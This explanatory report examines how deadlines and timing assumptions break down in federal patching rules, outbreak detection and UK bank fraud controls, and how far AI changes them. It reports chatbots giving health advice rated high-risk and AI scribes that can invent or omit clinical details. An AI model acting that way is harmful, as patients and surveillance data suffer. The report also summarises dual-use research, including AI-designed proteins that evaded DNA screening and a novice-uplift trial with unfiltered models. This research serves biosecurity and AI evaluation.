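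The overall median can also stay the same while both groups change. Suppose a company suffers five intrusions one year, lasting 2, 4, 11, 100 and 150 days, and five the next, lasting 1, 2, 11, 200 and 300 days. The median is 11 days in both years, although the fastest intruders now take half as long and the slowest stay twice as long. A lower median doesn't necessarily mean the company has become better at finding intruders. Criminals who demand a ransom reveal themselves, so dwell time can also fall because they make their demand sooner.

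Different kinds of intruders can break different timing assumptions, and slow ones can outlast a company's records. Many companies keep records of network activity for 90 days, which is enough only if they discover break-ins within that time. Kutscher describes espionage software that stayed in place for nearly 400 days. A company with 90-day records would have lost those of the original break-in about 300 days before it found the software.

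A security team might aim to examine every minor alert within four hours, assuming that a minor infection stays minor for most of a working day. In 2022, a team that met this target would have examined the alert within half the time a typical hand-off took. By 2025, the typical hand-off would have been over before anyone read the alert. Kutscher therefore advises companies to treat minor alerts as signs of a second, more serious intrusion.

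The handover time fell to 22 seconds because the first group now often installs the second group's malicious software during the original infection, which leaves little to hand over, not because criminals work 1,300 times faster. The second group may still take a while to start work. In one case from 2025, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity. A team that responded after 20 minutes could have arrived in time, but one that took the full four hours would have been almost three hours late.

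### The three-day deadline

On June 10, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued new patching rules for federal civilian agencies. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive, the deadline for repairing a flaw depends on four questions:

- Is the affected system exposed to the public internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that attackers have already used?
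- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would a successful attacker gain partial or total control of the system?

Agencies have three days to deal with the most dangerous combinations, two weeks for many other flaws and up to two months for less serious ones (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, Reuters). According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, some repairs can wait until the system's next major upgrade. An agency that cannot patch a system within three days can disable it or take it off the internet. This option is important for zero-days because an agency can use it before a patch exists.

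The directive also requires agencies, in certain cases, to check whether an intruder got in before they installed the patch (CISA, 2026). The accompanying guidance sets a timetable that starts when CISA adds a flaw to its catalog. An agency should decide within two hours whether the flaw needs this treatment, collect evidence and install critical patches within 24 hours, and write a report within 72 hours. The order matters because switching off or repairing a machine too early can destroy evidence of a break-in. But the timetable can't begin before the first attack, because CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has exploited it.

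CISA says it made the change because attackers often use known flaws and because setting priorities lets agencies postpone less important repairs. It also warns that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch and an attack. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that defenders could not take weeks to patch systems that attackers can exploit automatically on a large scale. He called the directive a first step against the growing abilities of new AI models. The argument about AI is mainly a forecast, but time-to-exploit had already fallen.

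Data from later in the year suggest that even three days may be too long for some flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports figures for July to September from the security company Rapid7. On average, attackers began to use serious flaws three days after they were made public, and 71 percent of the exploitation Rapid7 tracked began within a week. An agency that took the full two weeks allowed would have been at least a week late for most of these attacks.

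Rapid7 counted only 43 newly exploited flaws, so its percentages could change considerably from one quarter to the next. Rapid7 measures from when a flaw becomes public, while Google measures from when the patch comes out, and the two companies track different sets of flaws. The difference between Rapid7's three-day average and Google's earlier estimate of −7 days therefore doesn't show that attackers have slowed down.

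Nobody knows whether agencies can meet the new deadlines, because they don't have to follow them until December 7, 2026. The earlier record isn't encouraging. Under a 2021 directive, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The share of vulnerabilities that organizations fully repaired fell in 2025, from 38 percent the year before, according to Verizon's annual study of data breaches, as cited by the security company Tenable (2026). Verizon studies many kinds of organizations, so federal agencies may do better or worse.

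FedRAMP (2026), the government program that certifies the cloud services agencies use, states that most providers certified under its older rules scan for vulnerabilities once a month. If a flaw appears the day after a scan, the provider may not find it for about 30 days, ten times the shortest deadline. FedRAMP calls monthly scanning insufficient and will require new methods from December 7. Providers that aren't ready can keep their certification under a corrective plan until March 7, 2027, when FedRAMP will revoke it. Unless they have evidence to the contrary, providers must also assume that attackers can automate the use of a flaw.

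### How much of the change comes from AI

AI probably explains little of the change in these figures up to 2025. Time-to-exploit fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 64 days of that drop had occurred by 2024, well before the release of the AI models that worried the experts in Satter's report, such as Anthropic's Mythos. The mix of flaws may account for some of the decline, and software installed in advance accounts for much of the faster hand-off. Mandiant did find attackers using AI, including malicious programs that queried language models while they ran. But Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

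Rapid7's figures for late 2026 support the same conclusion. Only 8 percent of the threat reports that the company tracked involved an operational use of AI, and in the documented cases people still chose the targets. Christiaan Beek, who leads Rapid7's threat research, said that AI had caused an explosion in the discovery of vulnerabilities but not in their exploitation. The 8 percent figure may be too low, because investigators cannot always tell from an attacker's program whether AI helped to write it.

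The discovery of more flaws could still weaken a deadline, even if attackers never get faster. Each new flaw may need another patch, which the same staff have to install. An agency that can install 20 urgent patches in three days might miss the deadline if it receives 60. Unlike an attack that comes before the patch, a missed deadline would lower the compliance rate.

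## Disease surveillance: outbreak targets, reporting delays and screening lists

The first day of an outbreak is harder to establish than the release date of a software patch, which anyone can look up. Health officials learn of an infection only after a patient has seen a doctor, a laboratory has run a test and somebody has filed a report.

Suppose a woman catches a virus and falls ill five days later. She stays at home for three days to see if the fever passes, then goes to a clinic, where a doctor takes a swab for a laboratory to test.

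| Delay | Starts with | Ends with | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incubation | Infection | First symptoms | 5 days |
| Seeking care | First symptoms | Visit and swab | 3 days |
| Testing | Swab | Laboratory result | 2 days |
| Reporting | Laboratory result | Report to the health department | 1 day |
| Sequencing | Report | Genome, which shows whether the strain is new | 7 days |

Each row has its own reference event, so an indicator for one delay does not measure the others. The laboratory can accurately report a two-day turnaround whether the woman waits at home for three days or ten. Real delays vary much more than this. The gap between symptoms and report ranges from several days for influenza to months for tuberculosis, according to *Nowcast-It*, which describes a toolbox for correcting such delays.

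*Quantifying, Understanding, and Correcting for Delays in Routine Dengue Case Reporting* separates epidemiological delays, which are typical of a pathogen, from logistical ones, which come from the surveillance system. AI could change how soon a new pathogen appears, how long people wait before seeing a doctor, and how clinics write and file their records, though it doesn't change how long a given virus incubates or how it passes between two people.

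### The 7-1-7 target

Some countries now judge their handling of outbreaks by the 7-1-7 target, which dates from July 2021, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, a study of Liberia. The target is to detect every suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the responsible health authority within 1 day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within 7 days of notification. These actions include sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory and informing the affected community.

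In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) tested the target with health officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The officials chose 41 serious events from 2018 to 2022, reconstructed the dates from outbreak records and responders' accounts, and listed the causes of delays. For a disease new to the area, emergence was the day the first known patient felt ill. For a disease that was always present, it was the day cases exceeded the usual level by a preset amount.

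| Type of event | Events | Median time to detect | Median time to complete the response | Met all three targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral haemorrhagic fevers | 11 | 6 days | 3 days | 6 |
| Vaccine-preventable diseases | 10 | 16 days | 31 days | 0 |
| Respiratory diseases | 6 | 4 days | 4 days | 3 |
| Food- and waterborne diseases | 5 | 1 day | 17 days | 0 |
| Insect- and tick-borne diseases | 5 | 38 days | 4 days | 1 |
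| Other | 4 | 2 days | 7 days | 1 |
| All | 41 | 6 days | 8 days | 11 |

Officials met the detection target in 54 percent of events, the notification target in 71 percent and the response target in 49 percent, but all three in only 27 percent. They took a first action within a day of notification in 80 percent of events. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers didn't suspect the disease.

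The countries chose the events and assessed their own performance, so the percentages may not represent outbreaks in general. Bochner and colleagues left it to later research to determine whether countries that meet the target have fewer illnesses and deaths. The target is useful only if outbreaks are usually still small enough to contain after 15 days, and the study did not test whether they are.

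Thailand has since applied the target to every event that met its national criteria. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports that half of 1,435 events between January 2024 and June 2025 met all three parts of the target. For the diseases that Thailand classes as dangerous, officials completed 99 percent of responses on time but detected only 71 percent of events on time. Detection also depends more than the other steps on whether sick people go to a doctor.

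### Fifteen days of growth

A country meets the 7-1-7 target if it takes up to 15 days from an outbreak's emergence to a complete response, however fast the disease spreads. Under the growth formula used for the hotel's water tank, cases multiply in 15 days by about 4.4 if they double every 7 days, and by 32 if they double every 3 days.

Several simultaneous introductions multiply the total again:

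| Doubling time | Cases on day 15 from one introduction | Cases on day 15 from five introductions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 4.4 | 22 |
| 3 days | 32 | 160 |

If the five introductions happen in five districts, officials may record five separate events, each of which meets the target. With a 3-day doubling time, starting from five cases instead of one gives the disease a week's head start.

If cases double every 3 days, a country would have to finish all three steps in about six and a half days to keep growth to 4.4-fold. That is less time than the target allows for detection alone.

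These figures count only people who already have symptoms. If incubation takes five days, about 70 more people are already infected on day 15 in the single fast outbreak, compared with about three in the slow one. The response can't prevent those infections. Real outbreaks are less regular, since many introductions die out by themselves and a few patients infect dozens of others. The calculation therefore applies to outbreaks that take hold, not to every imported case.

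Fast-moving diseases already occur naturally, and so do simultaneous introductions, such as when several infected travellers arrive in the same week. AI would affect the risk if it helped more people create or release a dangerous biological agent.

### Asking a chatbot before a doctor

AI could also affect detection by changing when patients go to a clinic, since many people now ask a chatbot first. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organization, polled 1,343 US adults in early 2026 and found that 16 percent had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to seek care for a physical health problem. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a larger survey in June, found that 15 percent ever do so.

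*Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, a Gallup survey by Raynes and Maese, found that 14 percent of Americans who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days had skipped a healthcare visit because of what they learned. But most people in that survey used AI alongside ordinary care, and PBS concluded from KFF's figures that AI hasn't stopped people from seeing professionals.

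In a Saudi survey, *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 22 percent of participants had postponed a doctor's visit because AI reassured them, and 25 percent had sought care because AI recommended it. These effects might roughly cancel out in the number of visits, but clinics could still miss the infection behind an outbreak if chatbots reassure people with an ordinary-looking fever and alarm people with harmless headaches.

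None of these surveys measured how many days people waited or whether they had an infectious disease. Hutnyan (2026), in *Patient use of AI chatbots*, writes that researchers know "next to nothing" about patients who use AI this way.

A calculation can at least show how large the effect might be. Suppose a doctor raises the alarm after seeing ten patients with an unusual fever. If half stay at home, 20 people have to fall ill before the doctor has seen ten, so the alarm comes one doubling time later. If 14 percent stay at home, the alarm comes about 16 hours later when cases double every 3 days and a day and a half later when they double every 7 days. In both cases the outbreak is about 16 percent larger by the time the doctor raises the alarm. The 14 percent figure is probably too high because not everyone consults a chatbot.

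The 7-1-7 score might not show this delay. With a new disease, investigators can ask the first patients when they fell ill, so the time those patients spent at home counts towards detection. With a disease that is always present, the seven days start when recorded cases pass a threshold. If the threshold is 50 cases a week and half of the patients stay at home, 100 people a week have to fall ill before the seven days start. Officials could still detect the outbreak within seven days of its official emergence, even though it is twice as large.

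Countries with weaker health systems may face a greater risk from bad advice. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) draws on 15,555 real health conversations in four countries, including Brazil and Nigeria, which also took part in the 7-1-7 evaluation. Between 33 and 48 percent of conversations about symptoms or care were rated high-risk, compared with 8 to 12 percent of those about general health information. Newer versions of ChatGPT were no safer. The study doesn't show that outbreaks go unnoticed for longer, because a high-risk answer may not keep a contagious person at home instead of seeking care.

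A chatbot could also speed up detection by suggesting a rare disease that a health worker hasn't considered. That would address the most common obstacle Bochner and colleagues found, but the events they studied ended in 2022, too early to show whether chatbots have this effect.

### Medical notes written by AI

Once a patient reaches a doctor, AI can affect what enters the record. Many US hospitals now use ambient scribes, programs that listen to the conversation and draft the medical note. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, analysed 10,344 visits to an emergency department at Stanford. When doctors used the scribe, they spent about 73 seconds less per visit on notes during their shifts. They chose when to use it and did so more often for less urgent patients, but the estimate adjusts for urgency.

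Saving 73 seconds hardly matters for a target that allows a whole day for notification. A change in the content of the notes could matter more. Notes written with the scribe were about 690 characters shorter after the same adjustments, but the researchers did not measure which details were missing.

Suppose a health department counts a hospital's emergency visits in which the note mentions both fever and cough. Doctors record both symptoms for 50 out of every 100 patients who have them. The hospital then installs an AI scribe that records both for 80. The count rises by 60 percent, although no more people are ill. If the scribe instead leaves out cough more often than the doctors did, the count falls and could hide an outbreak.

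Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, warn that AI scribes can invent or omit details in notes, and that these errors can spread into registries and prediction models. They suspect these errors are more uniform than human ones and therefore harder to spot. But they note that doctors' own notes are far from perfect, partly because doctors copy old mistakes forward, and that few studies have followed AI errors into later analyses.

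Hospital bills show how much the recorded rate of a diagnosis can change. Blue Cross Blue Shield's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* examined hospitals that were recording a growing share of their patients as complex cases. HFMA, a healthcare finance association, reports that at the hospitals where this share grew fastest, maternity admissions with a diagnosis of anaemia from blood loss rose from 4 percent of the total in 2022 to 12.3 percent in early 2025. At hospitals where it grew slowly, they rose from 7.9 to 8.2 percent. A surveillance system counting this diagnosis at the first group would have shown a threefold increase in anaemia.

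The insurers link the trend to AI scribes and automated billing, but their evidence is that the changes happened at the same time. They also have a financial interest in the outcome because they pay the bills. HFMA quotes the opposing view that the software finds conditions doctors used to overlook. The fast-growth hospitals started well below the others, which fits that explanation, but they ended well above them.

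### Correcting recent counts for late reports

Nowcasting corrects recent case counts for late reports. To learn the usual delay, a health authority has to keep old versions of its figures. In the dengue study's example, the authority knows of 90 cases from a given week after one week, 95 after five weeks and 100 after ten, which is the final count. Reporting completeness, the share of the final count that has already arrived, is therefore 90 percent after one week and 95 percent after five. The authority can average these shares over many past weeks, then estimate the final count for a recent week by dividing its current count by the average share for that delay.

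Suppose 60 percent of cases are normally reported within a week. If a health authority has 60 reports after a week, it divides by 0.6 and estimates 100 cases. If clinics start using AI to fill in their report forms and 90 percent of cases are reported within a week, 60 reports represent only about 67 cases, and an authority that still divides by 0.6 will overestimate by 50 percent. If staff instead have to check so many AI drafts that only 40 percent of cases are reported within a week, 60 reports represent 150 cases, and the authority's estimate of 100 misses a third of them.

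The authority can eventually detect the mistake from late reports. If there are 100 cases and 90 are reported in the first week, the old method predicts another 60, for a total of 150. When only 10 more arrive, the authority can conclude that reporting has become faster. But this may take several weeks, and by then the authority might already have closed schools or moved staff.

Many nowcasting programs update their estimate of the delay automatically but take time to catch up. By default, the method in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* uses a history three times as long as the longest delay and estimates the delay from the more recent half, which is 15 weeks of data if the longest delay is ten weeks. If the share of cases reported promptly suddenly rises from 60 to 90 percent, only a third of those 15 weeks reflect the faster reporting five weeks later.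 In a simplified version with the same number of cases each week, the program would then use a share of 70 percent and estimate about 129 cases when there were 100.

Reporting speeds also change for reasons other than AI. *Joint Bayesian Nowcasting of Severe Acute Respiratory Illness and COVID‐19 Positives*, which uses data from Brazil, notes that delays can vary over time and between regions depending on the resources available for reporting. *An application of nowcasting methods* found that nowcasts of norovirus in England were better than forecasts that discarded the incomplete recent days, but could be less accurate when reporting was inconsistent. An authority that sees its delays shrink should check for new staff or a new computer system before attributing the change to AI.

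Nowcasting cannot correct for cases that are never reported. Reporting completeness compares early reports with the final number of reports, not with the number of people who are ill. If half of those people recover at home without seeking care, completeness can still reach 100 percent.

### What happened to Google Flu Trends

Sick people often search for their symptoms online before they see a doctor, so searches could in principle reveal an outbreak sooner than clinics do. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, was based on this idea. *Learning from pandemics* explains that the service gave almost immediate estimates of flu activity without any clinical or laboratory data.

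Google's engineers had compared 50 million search terms with past flu figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and kept those that matched best. With so many candidates, some matched by coincidence. The engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, for example, which is played in winter, when flu is common. Google revised the system after it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season.

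The revised version overestimated flu instead. By February 2013 it was predicting more than twice the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC reported, according to *The Parable of Google Flu*. Its estimates had been too high in almost every week since August 2011.

The most likely cause of the overestimates was a change in Google's search engine. Google announced in June 2011 that it had started suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a fever or cough. Both features could lead a person with a cold to search for flu. News coverage of a severe flu season may have contributed in early 2013, but it can't explain two years of overestimates. Outsiders couldn't confirm the cause because Google never published the 45 search terms it used.

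Here the number of flu searches per sick person changed, while the speed of the disease and of the reports did not. But the effect resembles that of the outdated nowcast, since both kept using a fixed conversion from signal to cases after the behaviour behind it had changed. Even three-week-old CDC figures predicted current flu levels better than Google did. Combining the two worked better still, with less than half of Google's average error.

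*Associations Between Online Search Trends and Outpatient Visits for Common Medical Symptoms* predicts that chatbots will further change people's search habits, which may again affect search-based surveillance. If people with fevers ask chatbots instead of search engines, flu searches will fall without any drop in flu cases. The CDC's independent count revealed Google's error, and signals collected as people turn to chatbots would need a similar count for comparison, preferably one that doesn't depend on the same patients' online habits.

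### Screening DNA orders against a list

Searches and clinic reports can reveal an outbreak only after people have fallen ill. Companies that make DNA to order try to act earlier. Their software compares each order with known threats, such as genetic material from dangerous organisms or the instructions for harmful proteins. This also depends on timing, because somebody must catalogue a threat before a customer orders it.

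AI tools for designing proteins could reverse that order of events. They can propose proteins that differ in sequence from those on the list but might still have a similar effect. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test screening software against such designs, and the software failed to flag thousands of them.

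The researchers and the software's developers then updated the screening tools. In a second test, the tools caught about 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. The designs existed only as computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have worked.

Before the update, a company could have screened every order and reported 100 percent compliance, and its records would not have shown the gap in the software. The researchers found the gap by testing the software with their own designs.

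The update helps against altered versions of known threats, but the software still needs something known to compare them with. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert said that predicting future dangerous proteins remains a significant challenge. Updating the list more often would shorten the time during which a newly recognized threat can pass screening, but it wouldn't help with a threat that nobody has recognized.

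Obtaining DNA is only part of the work, and a person without laboratory experience may fail at the rest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI removes that obstacle. The researchers gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025 to attempt tasks that together model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned about half to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

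Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, which is not a statistically significant difference. But with only nine successes in total, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

Other results in the trial suggest a modest benefit. People with AI tended to get further through the procedures and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the data were also compatible with no benefit. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

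AI helped novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. A developer that measured only such tasks could overestimate how much its model helps in a laboratory. The laboratory trial could underestimate how much current models help, because its participants used models from mid-2025 and developers have since released much stronger ones.

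## Fraud controls: speed limits, human-like behaviour and late confirmation

Many UK bank transfers go through Faster Payments, a system that normally delivers money almost immediately, but the bank may not learn for months that a payment was fraudulent. For example, a customer who believes she has bought shares may take a year to discover that the company doesn't exist.

Banks use some controls before the money leaves and others afterwards. Each relies on a different timing assumption:

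| Control | Clock starts | Timing assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Typing and navigation rhythm | Login | A thief or a program moves through the bank's website at a different pace from the customer |
| Account age | Opening of the account | Criminals use an account soon after opening it |
| Limit on payments per hour | First payment in the hour | Criminals have few accounts, so they need to send many payments from each |
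| Hold on a suspicious payment | Payment order | The bank becomes suspicious before the money leaves, and the customer sees through the scam before the hold ends |
| Customer's deadline for reporting | Payment leaves the account | Customers notice the loss in time |
| Deadline for suspicious-activity reports | Bank becomes suspicious | Police can still trace the money when the report arrives |

UK law sets periods for the last three. A bank normally has to credit the recipient by the end of the business day after it receives the order, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 impact assessment*. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* allow a bank that suspects fraud to wait until the end of the fourth business day. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, customers must report a payment they didn't authorize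 without undue delay and within 13 months. UK banks must report suspected money laundering to the authorities as soon as practicable, with no fixed number of days. US banks have long had 30 days from detecting the suspicious facts, so a bank can meet the deadline even if criminals emptied the account four weeks before the report.

Checks on typing and navigation can catch a thief who has the right password but doesn't behave like the account holder. They are less useful against authorized push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. The typing rhythm is then the account holder's own, although software might notice unusual hesitation. APP fraud accounted for 45 percent of the £1.28 billion that criminals stole in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body, compiles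 from its members' data.

Account age fails as a warning sign when criminals use someone else's established account. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), based on complaints from the public, describes a home buyer in Missouri who received an email with false payment instructions and sent more than $1.3 million to the account of a stranger, who was the victim of another scam. Such an account can be many years old. AI might also make it cheaper to keep many new accounts looking active until they age. That is only plausible, but BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, write in the foreword to UK Finance's report that criminals already use deepfakes when opening accounts.

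### Too slow to notice, too fast to trust

Suppose a bank blocks any account that makes more than five payments an hour. A criminal who controls one stolen account can make only five payments an hour without being blocked. But software that controls 1,000 accounts can make 5,000 payments an hour, five from each, and the bank's dashboard will show no account over the limit. If each payment is £100, the criminals take £500,000 in an hour.

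The limit still helps by capping what each account can send, but the possible loss also depends on how many accounts the criminals control, which the limit does not reduce. To notice the attack, the bank has to count across accounts, for example by checking how many customers have suddenly started to pay the same recipient.

Even that count can miss payments spread across many recipients. The FBI reports that criminals who take over an account can send 50 or more payments at once to different accounts at several banks. The sending bank could notice 50 payments from one customer, but each receiving bank might see only one or two. The FBI doesn't attribute these payments to AI, and conventional software can send them.

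British card fraud has also spread across more victims. UK Finance reports that the average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, and credits security measures such as one-time passcodes for the fall. Total card losses hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but the number of defrauded cards rose by about 366,000. A bank that watched only its total losses could have missed this increase. The figures don't show whether criminals used AI to reach the additional victims.

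A speed limit can also block honest customers. Suppose a parent asks an AI shopping agent to buy school supplies from eight shops. The agent places all eight orders within a minute, and the bank blocks the last three payments. The bank could raise its limit to eight an hour, but then the criminals with 1,000 accounts could make 8,000 payments an hour.

Visa acknowledges this problem in *From bot to buyer*, writing that purchases by agents "often trigger the very patterns that legacy fraud systems are calibrated to block". Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* reports that AI-driven traffic to US shopping websites grew by more than 4,700 percent in a year. But most visits don't end in a purchase, so this figure doesn't show how often fraud controls block a legitimate order.

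### Identifying an agent without timing it

In October 2025 Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets online shops recognize approved agents. Each agent digitally signs its messages with a secret key, and the shop uses a matching public key to check that the message came from that agent and that nobody has altered it. Visa's instructions for developers specify which parts of a message the agent has to sign. The agent can also pass on information about the payment and who the customer is.

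A shop that can verify the agent no longer has to judge its legitimacy by its speed. In the school-supplies example, eight orders in a minute would be normal for an approved agent acting for a known customer, but still suspicious for an unidentified program.

A valid signature identifies the agent but doesn't guarantee that the purchase is legitimate. The signature would be genuine even if a scammer persuaded a customer to send an approved agent to a fake shop, or a thief took over the customer's account with the agent's provider. A legitimate agent that Visa hasn't approved may also look like a malicious bot. Shops and banks therefore still need to check what an agent buys, who receives the money and whether the customer agreed to the purchase.

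### Learning from fraud that is already out of date

Many fraud detectors learn from past payments that somebody has labelled as fraudulent or honest. The label delay is the time until the bank knows which label is right. It determines how much use the detector can get from what it learns:

share of a tactic's lifetime left after the first confirmation = 1 − label delay ÷ lifetime of the tactic

Suppose a bank takes 90 days to confirm a case of fraud. If criminals use a tactic for 180 days, the bank confirms the first case halfway through that period, and the detector can learn to recognize the tactic while it is still in use. If criminals change tactics every 10 days, they have finished with about nine tactics before the bank confirms the first case of the first one.

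The detector's test results may not reveal this problem. A bank can measure the detector's catch rate only on cases with known labels. If confirming fraud takes 90 days, a catch rate of 95 percent reflects tactics that criminals used at least three months ago. The rate could stay at 95 percent for weeks after criminals switch to a tactic that the detector misses entirely.

A late label is still useful if criminals reuse something from the earlier fraud. After the Missouri home buyer complained in March 2025, the FBI had the receiving account frozen. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier case, the receiving bank questioned the transfer, and the city's bank was able to recall it.

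Labels also arrive faster for some kinds of fraud than for others. A customer who buys concert tickets from a fake seller finds out by the night of the concert, but UK Finance notes that victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise. Suppose 100 customers fall for fake sellers and 100 for fake investments in the same month. Three months later, the bank has confirmed 90 of the fake-seller cases but only 15 of the investment cases. A detector trained on these labels is given six times as many examples of fake sellers as of fake investments, although the two were equally common.

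Fast handling of complaints doesn't remove this delay. The UK's Payment Systems Regulator reports that firms closed 82 percent of APP claims within five business days and 98 percent within 35 between October 2024 and March 2026 (PSR, 2026). But a customer has to recognize the scam before making a claim. If that takes her a year and the bank settles her claim in five days, the label delay is still more than a year.

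### Why the latest month looks safest

Late confirmation can also make fraud appear to fall while it is rising. Suppose a bank processes one million payments a month. Fraud doubles between March and June, and at the end of June the bank counts the cases it has confirmed so far:

| Month of payment | Actual fraud cases | Share confirmed by end of June | Confirmed cases | Apparent fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
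| March | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 0.09% |
| April | 1,200 | 70% | 840 | 0.084% |
| May | 1,500 | 40% | 600 | 0.06% |
| June | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 0.02% |

The apparent fraud rate falls by more than three quarters, while the actual rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The bank can avoid this mistake by comparing months at the same age. If it normally confirms 10 percent of a month's cases by the end of that month, it knew of 100 March cases at the end of March and knows of 200 June cases at the end of June, which correctly suggests that fraud has doubled.

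This comparison fails if the label delay changes, just as nowcasting fails when clinics start to report at a different speed. Suppose scammers use AI chatbots to keep victims convinced for longer, so that the bank confirms only 5 percent of June's cases by the end of June. It then knows of 100 cases, the same number as at the end of March, and sees no increase. Human scammers could also cause this delay if they were patient enough to keep victims convinced for longer.

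Two measures of British fraud moved in opposite directions, which may be partly because they date cases differently. UK Finance's figure for APP losses through Faster Payments rose 20 percent, from £384 million in 2024 to £461 million in 2025. But an independent review found that such losses fell by about 21 percent, or £73 million a year, after October 2024, when the UK began requiring banks to reimburse victims (Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026)).

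The PSR explains that Frontier Economics, the consultancy that wrote the review, dates each scam by when the victim paid, while UK Finance uses the date when the bank closed the claim. If a victim paid in 2023 and the bank closed the claim in 2025, UK Finance would count the scam in its 2025 total. Dating by payment makes the most recent months look too low unless analysts allow for victims who haven't yet come forward. The two measures also compare different periods, so the dating methods may explain only part of the gap. UK Finance says that late discovery doesn't fully account for the rise in investment, romance and similar scams.

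### How much fraud involves AI

Official statistics count fraud in different ways, and only some record whether AI was involved:

| Figures for 2025 | Losses | Number | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Finance | £1.28 billion | 4.06 million cases | Cards or accounts that lost money, once a member firm has confirmed the fraud |
| FBI, all complaints | $20.9 billion | 1.01 million complaints | Complaints of internet crime, including some from people who complained more than once |
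| FBI, AI-related | $893 million | 22,364 complaints | Complaints that mention AI |

The AI-related complaints made up about 2 percent of the FBI's total and 4 percent of the losses. These shares could be too low because many victims don't realize a scammer used AI, or too high because a complaint about a fake AI company might mention AI even if people wrote every message. The FBI didn't use this category in 2023 or 2024, so we can't tell from its figures whether AI-related fraud has grown.

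Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. According to the FBI, scammers use AI to quickly generate thousands of different conversations and make videos in which celebrities appear to recommend an investment. Scams in which a caller pretends to be a relative in distress, sometimes with a cloned voice, cost victims more than $5 million.

Organized scam centres probably explain a larger share of the total. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than a third of all losses reported to the FBI. The FBI says criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most of these scams and force human trafficking victims to do the work. The centres may also use AI, so the $7.2 billion overlaps with the $893 million. But their business model relies on large numbers of people and doesn't require AI.

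Instant payments make stolen money harder to recover, but a shift towards them doesn't explain the recent rise in British APP fraud. Faster Payments accounted for 83 percent of APP losses in 2020 and 80 percent in 2025, according to UK Finance. Losses through international payments, a much smaller category, grew twice as fast in 2025 as losses through Faster Payments.

Banks' own accounts also suggest that AI has so far changed fraud gradually. Open Banking (2026), the UK body responsible for standards for payments through third-party apps, collected informal reports from firms. The firms said that fraud was becoming more sophisticated but had not changed fundamentally, and that manipulating customers was still the main method. These reports can't rule out a larger role for AI, because a bank sees the payment but usually not the conversation that led to it.

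### The case for and against holding payments

A hold gives the bank time to question a payment before the money leaves. Under rules HM Treasury introduced in October 2024, a UK bank that receives an order on a Monday has until the end of Tuesday to establish reasonable grounds for suspecting that somebody has deceived the customer. By then it must also tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it, unless the law forbids this. It can hold the payment for as long as it needs to make enquiries, but not past the end of Friday. The bank must pay any charges or interest the customer incurs because of the delay.

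The bank can use this time only if it stops the payment before Faster Payments delivers the money, so its software has to pick out suspicious orders within seconds. *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), adds that suspicion needs an objective basis in fact. An unusual payment is a reason to look more closely but not necessarily to hold it.

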